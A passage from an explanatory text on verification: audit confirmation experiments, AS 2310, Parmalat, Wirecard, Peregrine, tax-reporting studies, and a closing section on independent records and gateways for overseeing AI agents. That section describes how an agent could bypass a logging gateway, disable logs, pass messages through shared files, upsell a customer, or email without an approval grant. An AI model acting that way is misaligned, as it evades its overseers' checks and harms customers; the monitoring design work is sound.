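Of the 136 customers who received positive requests with wrong balances, 63 corrected the error and 42, or 40% of those who replied, signed to confirm the wrong balance. Customers objected more often to larger errors when the balance was too high, with 20 of 34 objecting to a balance that was 20% too high and 13 of 34 to one that was 5% too high.

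Reminders brought in more replies, but these were less accurate. Of the customers with wrong balances who answered the first positive request, 50 corrected the error and 20 confirmed the wrong balance. Of those who answered only after the second request, 13 corrected the error and 22 confirmed the wrong balance. An auditor who sends reminders to raise her response rate may therefore collect many confirmations from customers who sign only to stop the requests.

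Negative requests did much worse, with only 26 of 136 customers objecting. Part of the gap exists because Yeary sent reminders and prepaid envelopes only with the positive requests. But even before the reminders, the positive requests had produced 50 corrections.

In Yeary's experiment, 81% of customers with a correct balance confirmed it, and 31% of those with a wrong balance also confirmed it. At these rates, if one balance in ten is wrong, a reply confirming the balance after a positive request lowers the chance that it is wrong from 10% to about 4%. Silence after a negative request lowers the chance only to about 8%, even if customers never object to a correct balance.

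The blank requests avoided careless signatures, but customers left a third of them unanswered. Eight customers gave the wrong balance when the store's books were right, and an auditor would have had to investigate all eight.

### Earlier and later experiments

Yeary also reviewed earlier experiments. Davis, Neter and Palmer changed a code number on bank statements and asked customers to compare it with the original. Eugene Sauls, in *On the Problems of Nonresponse and Improper Response to Confirmation Requests*, instead overstated bank customers' loan balances by about 10%. Hubbard and Bullington's experiment used a petroleum distributor, and Warren's used a credit union.

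| Recipients | Noticed the error, positive request | Noticed the error, negative request |
|---|---|---|
| Bank customers, wrong code number (1967) | 59% | 44% |
| Bank borrowers (1969) | 43% | not tested |
| Petroleum customers (1972) | 46–51% | 35–44% |
| Credit union members (1973) | 29% | 17% |
| Clothing store customers (1974) | 44–49% | 19% |

The samples were small and the methods differed, so the differences between rows don't mean much. Sauls's figure, for example, comes from 30 customers who received no reminder. But in all five experiments, many recipients failed to report an error the researchers had planted.

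Experiments have had mixed results on whether people are more likely to report errors that hurt them than errors in their favor. Warren found that they were, but neither Yeary nor Hubbard and Bullington found a significant difference. This matters because a clerk who steals a customer's payment leaves that customer's balance too high, so the customer has a reason to complain. A company that hides income may leave the balance too low, and a customer who notices could save money by keeping quiet.

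Practising auditors surveyed by Armitage in *Accounts Receivable Confirmation Usage And Effectiveness* estimated detection rates 20 to 40 percentage points higher than the experiments had found. *An Investigation of Confirmation Response Timing* re-examined data from an earlier field experiment and found that wrong balances did not change how quickly people replied, so auditors can't rely on slow replies as a warning.

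*The effects of small monetary incentives on response quality and rates* (Engle and Hunton, 2001) describes a later, much larger experiment in which four newspaper companies sent 7,200 requests to their trade customers, some with a quarter or a dollar enclosed. The money brought more replies, but the replies were less accurate overall. They were more accurate when the balance was too high than when it was too low.

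This evidence deserves little weight without an independent replication. Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015) reported that a Bentley University investigation had concluded that James Hunton fabricated the data in two other papers. By then journals had retracted 31 of his papers, many because his co-authors could not produce the original data. The experiment's result about overstated balances, however, agrees with Warren's, which came from a separate source.

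Newer work mostly doesn't test whether banks correct false balances. Caster, Elder and Janvrin, in *An Exploration of Bank Confirmation Process Automation*, analysed data from the largest American electronic confirmation service. Fewer than 2% of electronic confirmations contained errors that required a second attempt. Auditors were almost five times as likely as bank employees to have made these errors, usually by entering an invalid account number. The study shows that the service delivers messages reliably, but the researchers didn't plant any false balances.

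Banks should be more reliable than the clothing store's customers, because their staff can look up an account instead of relying on memory. The main evidence on ordinary customers is still about 50 years old. People have since grown more suspicious of unsolicited messages, and many companies now tell their customers not to answer them, so response rates may well be lower today.

The experiments also involved real customers and innocent-looking errors, but in fraud cases the person replying may be part of the fraud. Caster, Elder and Janvrin (2008) reviewed actions by American regulators in *A Summary of Research and Enforcement Release Evidence on Confirmation Use*. They found auditors who had failed to check that replies were genuine, managers who colluded with customers, and hidden side agreements like the refrigerator dealer's.

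### The current American rules

The duty to confirm customers' debts, which dates from the McKesson & Robbins scandal, is now part of AS 2310. The PCAOB adopted the current version in September 2023, and the SEC approved it that December. It applies to audits of financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025, so most listed companies have now had at least one audit under it.

The new standard relies on what the PCAOB calls a "knowledgeable external source", which for a bank balance is normally the bank. The previous standard required auditors to seek confirmation of customers' debts in most cases, but had no such requirement for cash. For both, auditors must now either send confirmation requests or get reliable evidence by directly accessing information that the outside source maintains.

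An auditor could take the second option by viewing the company's account in the bank's own system. The bank can give her read-only access, since she doesn't need to make payments. But she has to control how she reaches the record. If the finance director logs in on his own laptop and shows her the screen, she could be looking at a copy of the bank's website that he built.

The auditor may conclude from experience that neither confirmation nor direct access is feasible for customers' debts, for example because the same customers never reply. She may then use outside evidence that has passed through the company, such as delivery papers or records of later payments. If the risk of a serious error is significant and she has used neither method, she must tell the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit.

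Under the new standard, an auditor can use negative requests only together with other tests of the accounts. She might do so, for instance, when the risk is low, she has tested the company's controls, and she has good reason to expect few objections. The old standard allowed negative requests as the only test for large numbers of small balances when the risk was low, and some large firms' manuals still permitted this when the PCAOB reviewed them.

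Most financial institutions now answer confirmation requests only through an electronic service they have chosen. This makes it harder for the company being audited to tamper with the post, but the auditor depends on the service. She must find out how it prevents people from intercepting or changing messages and check that those controls work. She must also consider whether the company could override them, for example because it owns part of the service or has a contract that gives it special access. If it could, she can't use the service.

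Auditors often do this by reading another accountant's report on the service's controls. According to the SEC notice, PCAOB staff found that some auditors had not evaluated these reports properly or had not considered which months they covered. Inspectors also found audits in which the company's own employees had helped send the requests or receive the replies, which is the same mistake as leaving letters in the wholesaler's mail tray.

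According to the notice, some auditors may put too little effort into confirmations to save money or avoid bothering the client and its customers, and investors can't easily see how well an auditor did the job. A stricter rule therefore helps only if someone checks whether auditors follow it.

Many other countries use the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Its standard on confirmations, ISA 505, took effect for periods beginning on or after December 15, 2009. It also requires auditors to control the requests and replies, but it doesn't require them to confirm cash or customers' debts. Another standard, ISA 330, requires them to consider whether to do so. ISA 505 also allows negative requests as the only test of a balance if the risk is low and several other conditions hold.

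Some commenters on the American proposal asked the PCAOB to bring its rules closer to the international ones, but it kept several differences. These may be smaller in practice, since some of the six largest accounting networks already required their auditors to confirm cash before the American rule changed.

### Parmalat and Wirecard

Forged bank confirmations have hidden large shortfalls in company accounts. Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, collapsed in December 2003 after Bank of America said that an account supposedly containing €3.95 billion did not exist. Parmalat's auditors had a confirmation on the bank's letterhead, but people at the company had forged it. The auditors had reportedly sent their request through Parmalat's own mail, so the company could intercept it and supply the answer.

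At Wirecard, a German payments company, the weak point was the choice of whom to ask for confirmation. Wirecard claimed that trustees, who hold money on someone else's behalf, had €1.9 billion for it in bank accounts, first in Singapore and later in the Philippines. The bank keeps the record of such an account. A genuine trustee should also know the balance, but one who colludes with the company can confirm any figure the company needs.

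Wirecard's auditor, EY, could not verify the company's reported bank balances in June 2020, and Wirecard filed for insolvency that month. The two Philippine banks said Wirecard was not their client and that the documents showing its balances were false. A Financial Times report from the same month, cited in the SEC notice, raised the possibility that EY had not confirmed earlier balances directly with the bank in Singapore.

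The documents named real banks that had no reason to exaggerate Wirecard's cash, but the banks had not written them, and the documents reached the auditor through people Wirecard had chosen.

AS 2310 would require an auditor to ask who maintains the record of the cash and to consider what she knows about that party's motives. This American rule did not apply to Wirecard, whose shares were not registered with the SEC. The rule also depends on the auditor's judgment. If she accepted the trustee as the knowledgeable source, she could follow the remaining steps correctly and still get a false answer.

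### Peregrine and the post office box

American brokers must keep their customers' money separate from their own. In 2012, Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Iowa, reported that it had more than $200 million of customers' money at US Bank, but the account contained about $5 million. The firm's owner, Russell Wasendorf, had been stealing from the account and forging its bank statements for almost 20 years.

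Wasendorf insisted that only he could open the bank's statements. He forged replacements with a scanner and image-editing software and gave them to his accounting staff, who could then reconcile the books to the forgeries every month without finding anything wrong.

The National Futures Association (NFA), which supervises futures brokers, wrote to the bank for confirmation, but the address it used was a post office box that Wasendorf had rented. He collected the letters, filled in the false balance and posted them back. The NFA sent the requests and received the replies itself, but it did not control the address.

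One man had written both the statements and the confirmations that seemed to support them. In the formula for records that fail together, *c* was therefore close to 1, and the confirmations added almost no evidence.

In 2012 the NFA began sending its requests straight to the bank through an electronic service, so Wasendorf could no longer intercept them. The fraud came out that July, when he left a written confession. He later pleaded guilty and received a 50-year prison sentence.

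### Daily reports from banks to supervisors

In 2013 the NFA and CME Group, an exchange operator that also supervises brokers, stopped waiting for an annual audit and introduced a system in which banks and other institutions report customer account balances to them every day. Software compares these balances with the ones the broker reports and flags any differences. Britain's rules for payment firms instead require the firm to make the daily comparison itself.

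This removes several of the steps that went wrong at Peregrine. Nobody has to look up an address for each request, and the broker doesn't handle the reply. Daily reports also make it harder to hide a shortfall by borrowing money for the day of the check. A broker that is $10 million short needs a loan for only one night if it is checked once a year, but it would need the loan every night with daily reports.

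The supervisor still has to know which accounts to include and verify that each report comes from a real institution. If it accepted a bank's contact details from the broker without checking them, it could repeat the mistake with the post office box.

The daily reports cover the money in the accounts but not what the broker owes its customers. Suppose a broker owes customers $100 million, has lost $20 million of their money, and tells the supervisor that it owes only $80 million. The bank also reports $80 million, so the figures match. To detect the missing $20 million, the supervisor would have to ask customers what they are owed, choosing them from a list that the broker could not shorten.

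## How much independent records reduce misreporting

Tax is a good place to measure how much checks achieve in ordinary use, because millions of people declare their own income and the tax authority has independent records of only some kinds of income. Cases like Parmalat and Peregrine show how a check can fail, but not how much checks usually achieve.

### Wages, interest and weekend jobs

Suppose a cook in the United States earns $30,000 in wages, $400 in bank interest, and $5,000 in cash from repairing refrigerators on weekends. Her employer and her bank each report what they paid her to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), whose computers compare these reports with her tax return. If she declares only $25,000 of wages, the IRS can see the gap. If she leaves out the repair income, her return still agrees with every report, because her customers don't report what they paid her.

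The employer has little reason to help her understate her wages. It deducts them from its own taxable profit, so a lower figure would raise its tax. It also takes income tax out of her pay and sends it to the IRS (*withholding*). Withholding is a preventive control, since the IRS has most of the money before she files a return. They could still agree that she gets part of her pay in cash and report none of that cash.

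The IRS measures misreporting as the net amount that people understate, as a percentage of what they should have reported. The IRS gives these rates for three groups of income:

| What the IRS receives | Example | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the payer, and withheld tax | Wages | 1% |
| Reports from the payer, but no withheld tax | Bank interest | 6% |
| Few reports or none | Weekend repairs | 55% |

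Income in the last group accounts for $179 billion of the $381 billion in tax that individuals underreported for 2022, according to *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a research group. Small businesses outside farming account for $117 billion of that.

These are the latest figures, but the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) explains that the 2022 projections assume people misreport each kind of income at the same rate as in audits of 2014–2016 returns. The projections therefore don't reflect any change in Americans' honesty since then. Barry Johnson, who used to run the IRS's research division, writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the update for 2023 is overdue.

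The 55% is also less certain than the 1%. Auditors can check wages against the employer's report, but they have to search bank deposits, receipts and the taxpayer's answers for signs of unreported cash, so the IRS adds a statistical estimate of what they missed. The rates include honest mistakes, which can be common even where nobody gains from them, as in the retailer's stock records.

Independent reports probably don't explain the whole gap between 1% and 55%. People who want to hide income may choose work that pays in cash, and a refrigerator repairer has more chances to make an arithmetic mistake than an employee copying one figure from a form.

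### The Danish audit experiment

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied whether most people pay their taxes because they don't want to cheat or because they can't. They worked with the Danish tax authority, which thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 individual filers and deliberately left the other half unaudited.

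Ordinary audits target returns that look suspicious, so they overstate how much the average person evades. Auditing people at random avoids this. In the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, the evasion rate was 0.3% for income that a third party had reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer had reported.

Someone other than the taxpayer also reported about 95% of all income. People therefore evaded tax on roughly 0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 37%, or about 2%, of their income. A country can have very low evasion overall even if people hide more than a third of the income that nobody else reports.

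Like the American figures, this compares two kinds of income, and nobody assigned third-party reporting at random. The audits also counted only evasion that auditors found. Cash that left no trace would be missing from the 37%, so the true rate for self-reported income was probably higher.

Results from the next year were better evidence that checks change behaviour. People who had been audited declared substantially more self-reported income than people who had not. The authority also sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The letters raised self-reported income too, and those that stated a higher chance of an audit raised it more.

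The letters changed what people declared before any auditor had looked at the new return. A check such as reconciliation can therefore reduce misreporting without finding any, if the agent expects it.

### Ecuador's letters to companies

Collecting reports of what customers paid the weekend repairer might not bring her misreporting down from 55% to near 1%. Her taxable profit is her income minus her costs, and the customers' reports would cover only her income, so she could still overstate her costs.

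Ecuador's tax authority tried something similar with companies, which pay tax on their profits. To claim deductions on their value-added tax returns, companies there have to list how much they bought from each supplier. The authority could estimate a company's sales by adding up the purchases its customers reported. It also used data from card companies, customs and banks.

These records were useful because a buyer who wants a deduction has a reason to list every purchase. They were incomplete because consumers who pay cash don't file lists, so the total of the listed purchases was usually a minimum for the company's revenue. A company that declared less had probably underreported. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found declared revenue below this minimum in 24% of returns.

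In 2011 and 2012 the tax authority emailed almost 8,000 notices to companies that had declared less revenue than it had found, asking them to correct old returns. The notices about 2008 mentioned only that there was a discrepancy. The notices about 2009 and 2010 also gave the amount of revenue the authority had found.

Most companies did nothing, and between 11% and 19% filed a corrected return, depending on the year. Some never saw the notice, since about 7% of the emails bounced and others probably went to people who had left. The authority could do little about the gaps the comparison had found, because it could prosecute a company for ignoring a notice only if it had delivered the notice by hand, which was too expensive.

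When the letter gave the authority's revenue figure, 36% of the companies that filed a correction matched it exactly, and those that raised their reported revenue added an average of 93 cents for each dollar of the gap between their figure and the authority's. When the letter gave no figure, companies didn't know how much revenue the authority had found, and those that raised their reported revenue added an average of only 36 cents per dollar.

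Telling companies the figure also had a drawback, because it was a minimum and a company that matched it exactly may still have been hiding cash sales. Blind stock counts avoid a similar problem by not showing counters the expected quantity.

### How the extra revenue disappeared

The companies also raised their declared costs, by an average of 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. A sample letter in the study shows what this means. The company had declared revenue of $190,500 and the authority had calculated $255,300, a gap of $64,800. At the average rates, the company would have changed its return as follows:

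| | Change ($) |
|---|---|
| Declared revenue | +60,300 |
| Declared costs | +57,900 |
| Taxable profit | +2,400 |
| Tax | +510 |

The tax figure is based on Ecuador's rules at the time, which gave employees 15% of profit and taxed the rest at 25%. If the company had not raised its reported costs, it would have owed about $12,800 more, so the extra costs eliminated 96% of the additional tax the letter should have produced.

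Some of those costs may have been real. Carrillo and colleagues explain why with a model in which the authority is more likely to audit companies whose profit looks low for their size. A profit of $100 is more believable on sales of $1,000 than on $1 million. A company that wants to declare a profit of $100 is therefore less likely to be audited if it looks small, so it may leave out real costs along with sales. The data partly fit this model, since 26% of returns listed lower costs than suppliers and customs had reported.

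Once the letter sets a minimum for the revenue a company can report, the company can no longer look small, but it still chooses what costs to report. Reporting higher costs reduces its tax but also its profit rate, which makes an audit more likely, so in theory it might offset only part of the new revenue. In practice, the companies offset nearly all of it.

The evidence fits badly with another possible explanation, that companies were honestly correcting careless returns. Of the notified companies, 28% had declared no revenue, and more than half of the gaps exceeded $50,000. Companies put the new costs in categories that were hard to check, most often "Other Administrative Costs". The authority could match some costs with suppliers' reports, but these covered only part of what companies spent. To tell whether an extra $57,900 was genuine, it would have had to send an auditor, which the matching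 was meant to avoid.

The study compared each company's return before and after the letter, without a control group. The change measures the letter's effect only if companies wouldn't have corrected their returns anyway, which seems likely because companies that received no letter almost never amended old returns. The averages for revenue and costs come only from companies that raised the revenue they reported, and the authority chose whom to notify partly by the size of the gap, so the result may not hold for typical companies.

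### Misreporting moves to the unmatched line

The same thing can happen in a shop. Suppose the cashier has been adding $300 a month to the baker's bill and keeping the difference. When the owner begins asking the baker what the shop paid, the cashier stops and instead records $300 a month of false purchases of cleaning materials from shops the owner never contacts. The baker's bill falls by $300 but total expenses don't change, so an owner who looks only at the baker's bill will think the check has saved her money.

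The principal should judge a new check by how much it changes the total, because the agent can offset a correction to one line by changing others. If the agent offsets a fraction *s* of the correction, the total changes by only 1 − *s* of it. In Ecuador, the correction was 93 cents per dollar of the gap and *s* was 0.96, so the total changed by only 3.7 cents.

The size of *s* depends on where the agent can move the misreporting. A Danish employee whose whole income comes from one employer and one bank has few lines on the tax return that third parties don't report. A company has hundreds of costs, and it pays many of them to people who file no reports. Comparing 1% misreporting on wages with 55% on business income therefore exaggerates how much a few more reports would reduce misreporting of business income, unless those reports also cover costs.

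Carrillo and colleagues expect the same behaviour even in richer countries with stronger governments, wherever records cover only part of a return. They note that Slemrod and colleagues reported consistent results in 2015. They also cite Yang's 2008 study of customs in the Philippines, where closing one way of avoiding duty led importers to use another.

An owner can look for this shift. If cleaning expenses jump by about the same $300 in the month she starts checking the baker's bill, she has good reason to ask for the cleaning receipts. An agent who expects this can spread the $300 over ten small expenses or wait a few months before adding it.

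### When the agent pays the checker

Customers and employers have their own reasons to report accurately, but an outsider whom the agent chooses and pays may not. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to have outside auditors measure their emissions and send the readings to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. Auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, which would be unlikely if they were genuine.

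The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One kept the old system. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, paid all auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent engineers repeat some measurements without warning. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, so more accurate reporting changed their behavior too. Auditing firms that worked in both groups reported more truthfully under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

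The researchers assigned the rules at random, so their experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the tax comparisons. But they introduced the assignment, payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Repeat measurements alone might have been enough, or auditors might have kept pleasing their clients and accepted the risk of an occasional bad result.

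### What fraud investigators report

Company fraud is harder to measure because nobody audits a random sample of companies for theft. The largest collection of cases comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which someone used their job to steal from or defraud their employer. ACFE members investigated these cases in 143 countries and territories between January 2024 and September 2025.

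ACFE asked how each fraud first came to light. The table shows the five main methods.

| First detected by | Share of cases | Median duration | Median loss | Cases behind the loss figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months | $138,000 | 341 |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months | $138,000 | 162 |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months | $93,000 | 145 |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months | $133,000 | 81 |
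| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months | $163,000 | 77 |

Reconciliation first exposed about one fraud case in twenty, and tips exposed more than eight times as many. Frauds that reconciliation exposed ended four months sooner but cost slightly more. The loss figures are uncertain because they cover fewer than half of the cases and a chart elsewhere in the report gives different medians.

In 7% of the cases, thieves had forced or altered a reconciliation to hide the fraud, more than the 5% in which a reconciliation first exposed it.

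The 5% understates the effect of reconciliation, mainly because it leaves out the frauds that reconciliation prevents. Suppose 100 cashiers are stealing from their shops, and the owners begin monthly bank reconciliations. Seventy of the cashiers stop. Of the 30 who continue, reconciliation catches three, and the other 27 steal in ways that leave no trace at the bank. If all 30 are eventually discovered, reconciliation will have detected 10% of the known frauds, a figure that doesn't count the 70 cashiers who stopped. The Danish letters are evidence that people respond to a check they expect, although the letters concerned tax and not theft.

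ACFE also records only the method that first exposed each fraud. If an employee reports a colleague and an accountant then uses the bank statement to prove the theft, ACFE counts the case as a tip. Reconciliations can also find a theft while it is still too small for the company to think an investigator worth hiring, so the case never reaches ACFE.

Some tips are close to reconciliations. Customers sent 21% of the tips and suppliers 11%. A customer who complains that a shop billed her for something she had already paid for has compared her records with the shop's. Unlike the people in the confirmation experiments, she noticed the error without a letter from an auditor.

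Tips also expose frauds that comparing records can miss, such as the bribed buyer's inflated refrigerator prices. A colleague may have overheard him agree to the price. Corruption, which includes bribery, occurred in 45% of the cases.

### Why the losses don't measure the effect

ACFE suggests that active methods, such as reconciliation and surveillance, can uncover fraud up to four times as fast as passive ones, such as notification by the police. The median time to detection was 6 months for surveillance and 24 months for police notification. But the methods may find different frauds. Reconciliation can catch a theft that shows up in a bank statement the next time the records are compared, while other thefts can continue until someone reports them. The frauds left for the police to find are therefore likely to be old, whether or not reconciliation sped up the detection of any fraud.

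Frauds found by reconciliation may have a higher median loss because the method is better at finding thefts that pass through a bank account, which tend to be larger. Tampering with cheques and payments cost a median of $114,000, while theft of cash on hand cost $20,000, and a bank statement is much better at showing the tampering. The higher median therefore doesn't show that reconciliation lets thieves take more.

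Companies that reconcile their accounts differ from those that don't in other ways. They may have more staff, better managers or more money to steal. ACFE's members also chose which cases to submit, and ACFE says the data don't represent all occupational fraud. The data omit undiscovered frauds, and weak checks would leave more frauds undiscovered.

A company with many branches could better measure how much daily reconciliation reduces theft by introducing it at a random half of them. It would need a measure of loss that didn't depend on reconciliation, such as a surprise count at every branch by people who didn't know which branches had started reconciling. Comparing the number of thefts discovered could mislead, because the branches with the new check might find more thefts even if fewer took place.

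## Which independent records exist for what AI agents do

Taxpayers misreport a much smaller share of their income when an employer or a bank also reports it. Nobody files such reports about an AI agent, but many of its actions pass through a bank, a supplier or another service that keeps its own records.

Suppose the refrigerator wholesaler uses an AI agent to keep its warehouse stocked. The agent reads stock levels from the company's database, checks prices on suppliers' websites, emails suppliers, places orders and pays for them. The harness logs each step. The owner wants to know who else records these steps, and whether those records would include a step missing from the log.

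### An inventory by type of action

The table gives the usual arrangements, though individual services differ.

| Action | Who writes the outside record | Who can change it | What it holds | Whom it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The bank or card company | The bank or card company | Amount, date, payee | The account or card |
| Email | The company's mail gateway and the recipient's mail provider | Each one's administrators | Sender, recipient, time, sometimes a fingerprint of the attachment | The mail account |
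| Code change | The service that hosts the code | The project's administrators can often rewrite the visible history | The changed lines and the time of upload | The account that uploaded it |
| Package release | The public registry that distributes the software | The publisher can usually withdraw a version but not replace it | The files, version number and time | The publisher's account |
| Cloud operation | The cloud provider | The customer's administrators can delete their own copies | Changes to servers, storage and permissions | The account or access key |
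| Request to someone else's website | The website's owner | The website's owner | Time, page, network address | A network address, or an account if the visitor logged in |
| Database write | The database software | The database's administrators | The changed rows, and often the account | Often one account for a whole application |
| Order of goods | The seller and the carrier | The seller and the carrier | Items, price, delivery address, delivery time | The customer's account |
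| Call to the model | The company that hosts the model | That company | Time, amount of text, sometimes the text itself | The access key |

The bank statement will include a payment that the agent left out of its log, but an order on credit won't appear there until someone pays the invoice. For those orders, the owner can ask each supplier for a list of everything it has billed her, which the supplier has good reason to make complete because it wants to be paid. But she can ask only the suppliers she knows about, so an order placed with another supplier might stay hidden until the goods or the invoice arrived.

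The three-way match still works if the AI agent writes only one of the three documents. If the agent both places the order and records the goods as received, someone in the warehouse should write the receiving report instead.

Each code change has an author's name and a date, but the uploader's software fills in both, so an AI agent could submit a change under a colleague's name. The hosting service separately records which account uploaded the change, and a checker should rely on that record.

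The main cloud providers log changes by default, such as creating a server or deleting stored data. Customers generally have to turn on logging of individual file reads. An agent with administrator permissions could turn it off again, but the default log would normally include that change.

A website's owner controls its log, and the wholesaler usually has no right to see it. The log typically omits what a visitor typed into a form. It may describe the visitor's software, but the software supplies that description and can falsify it.

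The database is a less independent record because the wholesaler's own staff run it. Its log is independent of the AI agent only if the agent and the people who run the harness cannot edit it. If the agent shares an account with the order system, the log may not show which of them changed a stock figure.

A company that hosts a model usually charges by the amount of text, so it has a reason to count every call. If the harness logged 200 calls in a day and the bill shows 260, 60 calls need explaining. But the bill doesn't show what the agent did, because the harness carries out the actions. If the wholesaler runs the model on its own computers, no outsider records the calls.

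### What leaves no outside record

If the wholesaler keeps its customer list on the computer where the agent runs, the agent can read the list without any other company recording it. If the agent then sent an email containing names from the list, the mail gateway would record the email but might not reveal that the names were in it. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) describes how a company may allow an agent to read customer data and also to send email, yet the two actions together can amount to a leak.

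An agent's private reasoning doesn't reach outsiders either. A supplier's records would show that the agent paid $620 for a refrigerator, but not whether it had overlooked a cheaper offer or ignored it. The model may produce text explaining its choice, and the company hosting it may keep that text, but the text is still the agent's own account of why it acted.

Two AI agents on one computer can exchange messages through a shared file, so nothing crosses a network where an outsider could record it. If both agents use a model that another company hosts, that company may receive some of the messages, but it would have to work out that calls from two agents belonged to one conversation.

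Persuasion is hard to check even when every payment is on record. Suppose the agent answers customers in a chat window on the wholesaler's website and talks one of them into a $300 warranty he doesn't need. The bank records a payment that the customer approved. Unless he saved the conversation, the wholesaler's software has the only transcript. Even a complete transcript wouldn't show whether he would have bought the warranty anyway.

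By the same-records lemma, the owner can't support a claim such as "the agent never read the customer list" if a month in which the agent did read it would leave the same records. She can make this claim checkable by moving the list to a storage service that logs every read, deleting the local copy and making sure the agent can't edit the service's log.

### Gateways and other places to record

Where no outside record exists, the principal can often create one. One way is to send the agent's requests through a *gateway*, a program that records each request and passes it on to the service the agent is using. The wholesaler could send all of the agent's orders and payments through a gateway that its IT staff run, as the firm in Zhao's teaching case does with email.

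Errico compares a gateway with three other places where a company could monitor an agent.

| Where the recording happens | What it covers | What it misses | Who controls the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gateway between the agent and its tools | Tool calls that go through the gateway | Direct web requests and database connections, local files, typed commands | Whoever runs the gateway |
| Inside the agent's own software | Tools that developers have connected to the recorder, and often the user's request and the model's reasoning | Tools that developers did not connect | The agent's developers |
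| The computer's operating system | Files the agent's program opens and network connections it makes | The purpose of each step and the contents of encrypted traffic | The computer's administrators |
| Inside a vendor's service | Whatever the vendor makes available | Everything else | The vendor |

The recorder inside the agent's software can collect the most detail, but it is the least independent, since the people who build the agent control it. The operating system's record is harder for the agent to avoid but much less detailed. It might show that the agent's program connected to a mail server at 10:02, but not whom it wrote to.

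The wholesaler could use the operating system's record to check whether all the agent's connections go through the gateway. If the agent is supposed to use only the gateway, a connection to any other address means the agent bypassed it. The IT staff could also block such connections, which would be a preventive control. In Errico's design, the agent's requests fail if the gateway breaks down, so they don't go through unrecorded.

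The last row matters to customers who rent an AI agent from another company. They don't control the network or the software, so they depend on the vendor for records of what the agent did inside the vendor's service. They can still use records from their own bank and suppliers.

A gateway also collects information about people, including customers who wrote to the agent. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields the check needs and limiting who can see them and for how long. A check on approvals may need only the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, not the text of the email.

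### The March emails

Zhao's invented teaching case compares three logs of one AI agent's emails. It illustrates the reasoning without measuring how well it works.

The firm says that "a person approves every external email". Zhao restates this as a claim an auditor can check: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a *grant*, a permission that specifies the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, before the agent sends the email. An *authorisation server*, a program that issues and records permissions, must hold the grant.

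The new claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, and one grant can cover several documents for the same recipient.

The agent writes its own log, the authorisation server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries. The firm's identity team exports the server's log, and its IT staff export the gateway's.

The auditor starts with only the agent's settings, which include an approval step and let the agent email any address. The settings show what the agent could do but don't record any emails, so the auditor can't yet tell whether the claim about March is true. The auditor then reads the logs.

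| Email | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names a grant | A person approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment | Met the policy |
| tx-23 | A confirmation in the chat window, no grant | Complete for the period, no matching grant | Violated the policy |
| tx-31 | No grant and no reference number | Lost for that hour | Undecidable |
| Fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Undecidable |

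For tx-19, the server logged the approval at 10:02:11 on March 4, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged its delivery at 10:02:15. The attachment's fingerprint, which the gateway calculated itself, also matched. These records show that one email complied, but the auditor would have to match every other delivery in March before supporting the claim.

Two days later the agent sent tx-23 to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation under the account of a user named Alvarez, but the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant for the email. This one email therefore contradicts the claim for the whole month.

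The record of Alvarez clicking a button to confirm doesn't satisfy P-7, which requires a grant from the server. There is no such grant. The agent's own interface wrote the record, much like the cashier writing "agreed by phone" next to a payment. The verdict doesn't show that Alvarez objected to the email or is legally responsible for it.

The firm lost the server's log for the hour of tx-31 while moving its storage. A grant may have existed, so reporting a violation would be wrong. Zhao recommends reporting the lost log as a separate record-keeping fault. The agent's log also lacks the reference number that would help the auditor match the email with any other record of it.

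It is unclear whether the fourth email is another violation. The gateway delivered it and the server has no grant for it, but the claim covers only emails that the agent sent, and an employee could have sent this one by hand from the shared account. In that case, its absence from the agent's log is not an error.

If the gateway had recorded a connection from the agent's program, the auditor would know that the agent had sent an email without a grant and that its log was incomplete. Nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint of that log, so the firm could also have rewritten it and signed it again.

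To a customer or regulator, none of the three logs is independent, because the firm could delete the fourth email from the gateway's log before exporting it. An outsider could ask recipients for their copies, as an auditor writes to a company's customers, but would first need to know who the recipients were.

Zhao suggests putting a reference number on every email, having the gateway record which program connects to it, giving another party a checkpoint of the agent's log, and having the gateway check for a grant before it delivers anything. The last change would have stopped tx-23 from leaving the firm.

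Zhao has not yet tested the method. A test would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete some of the records, and count how often auditors reached the right verdict, including "undecidable". It would also count false accusations and measure how long each check took.

### Two incidents on other people's systems

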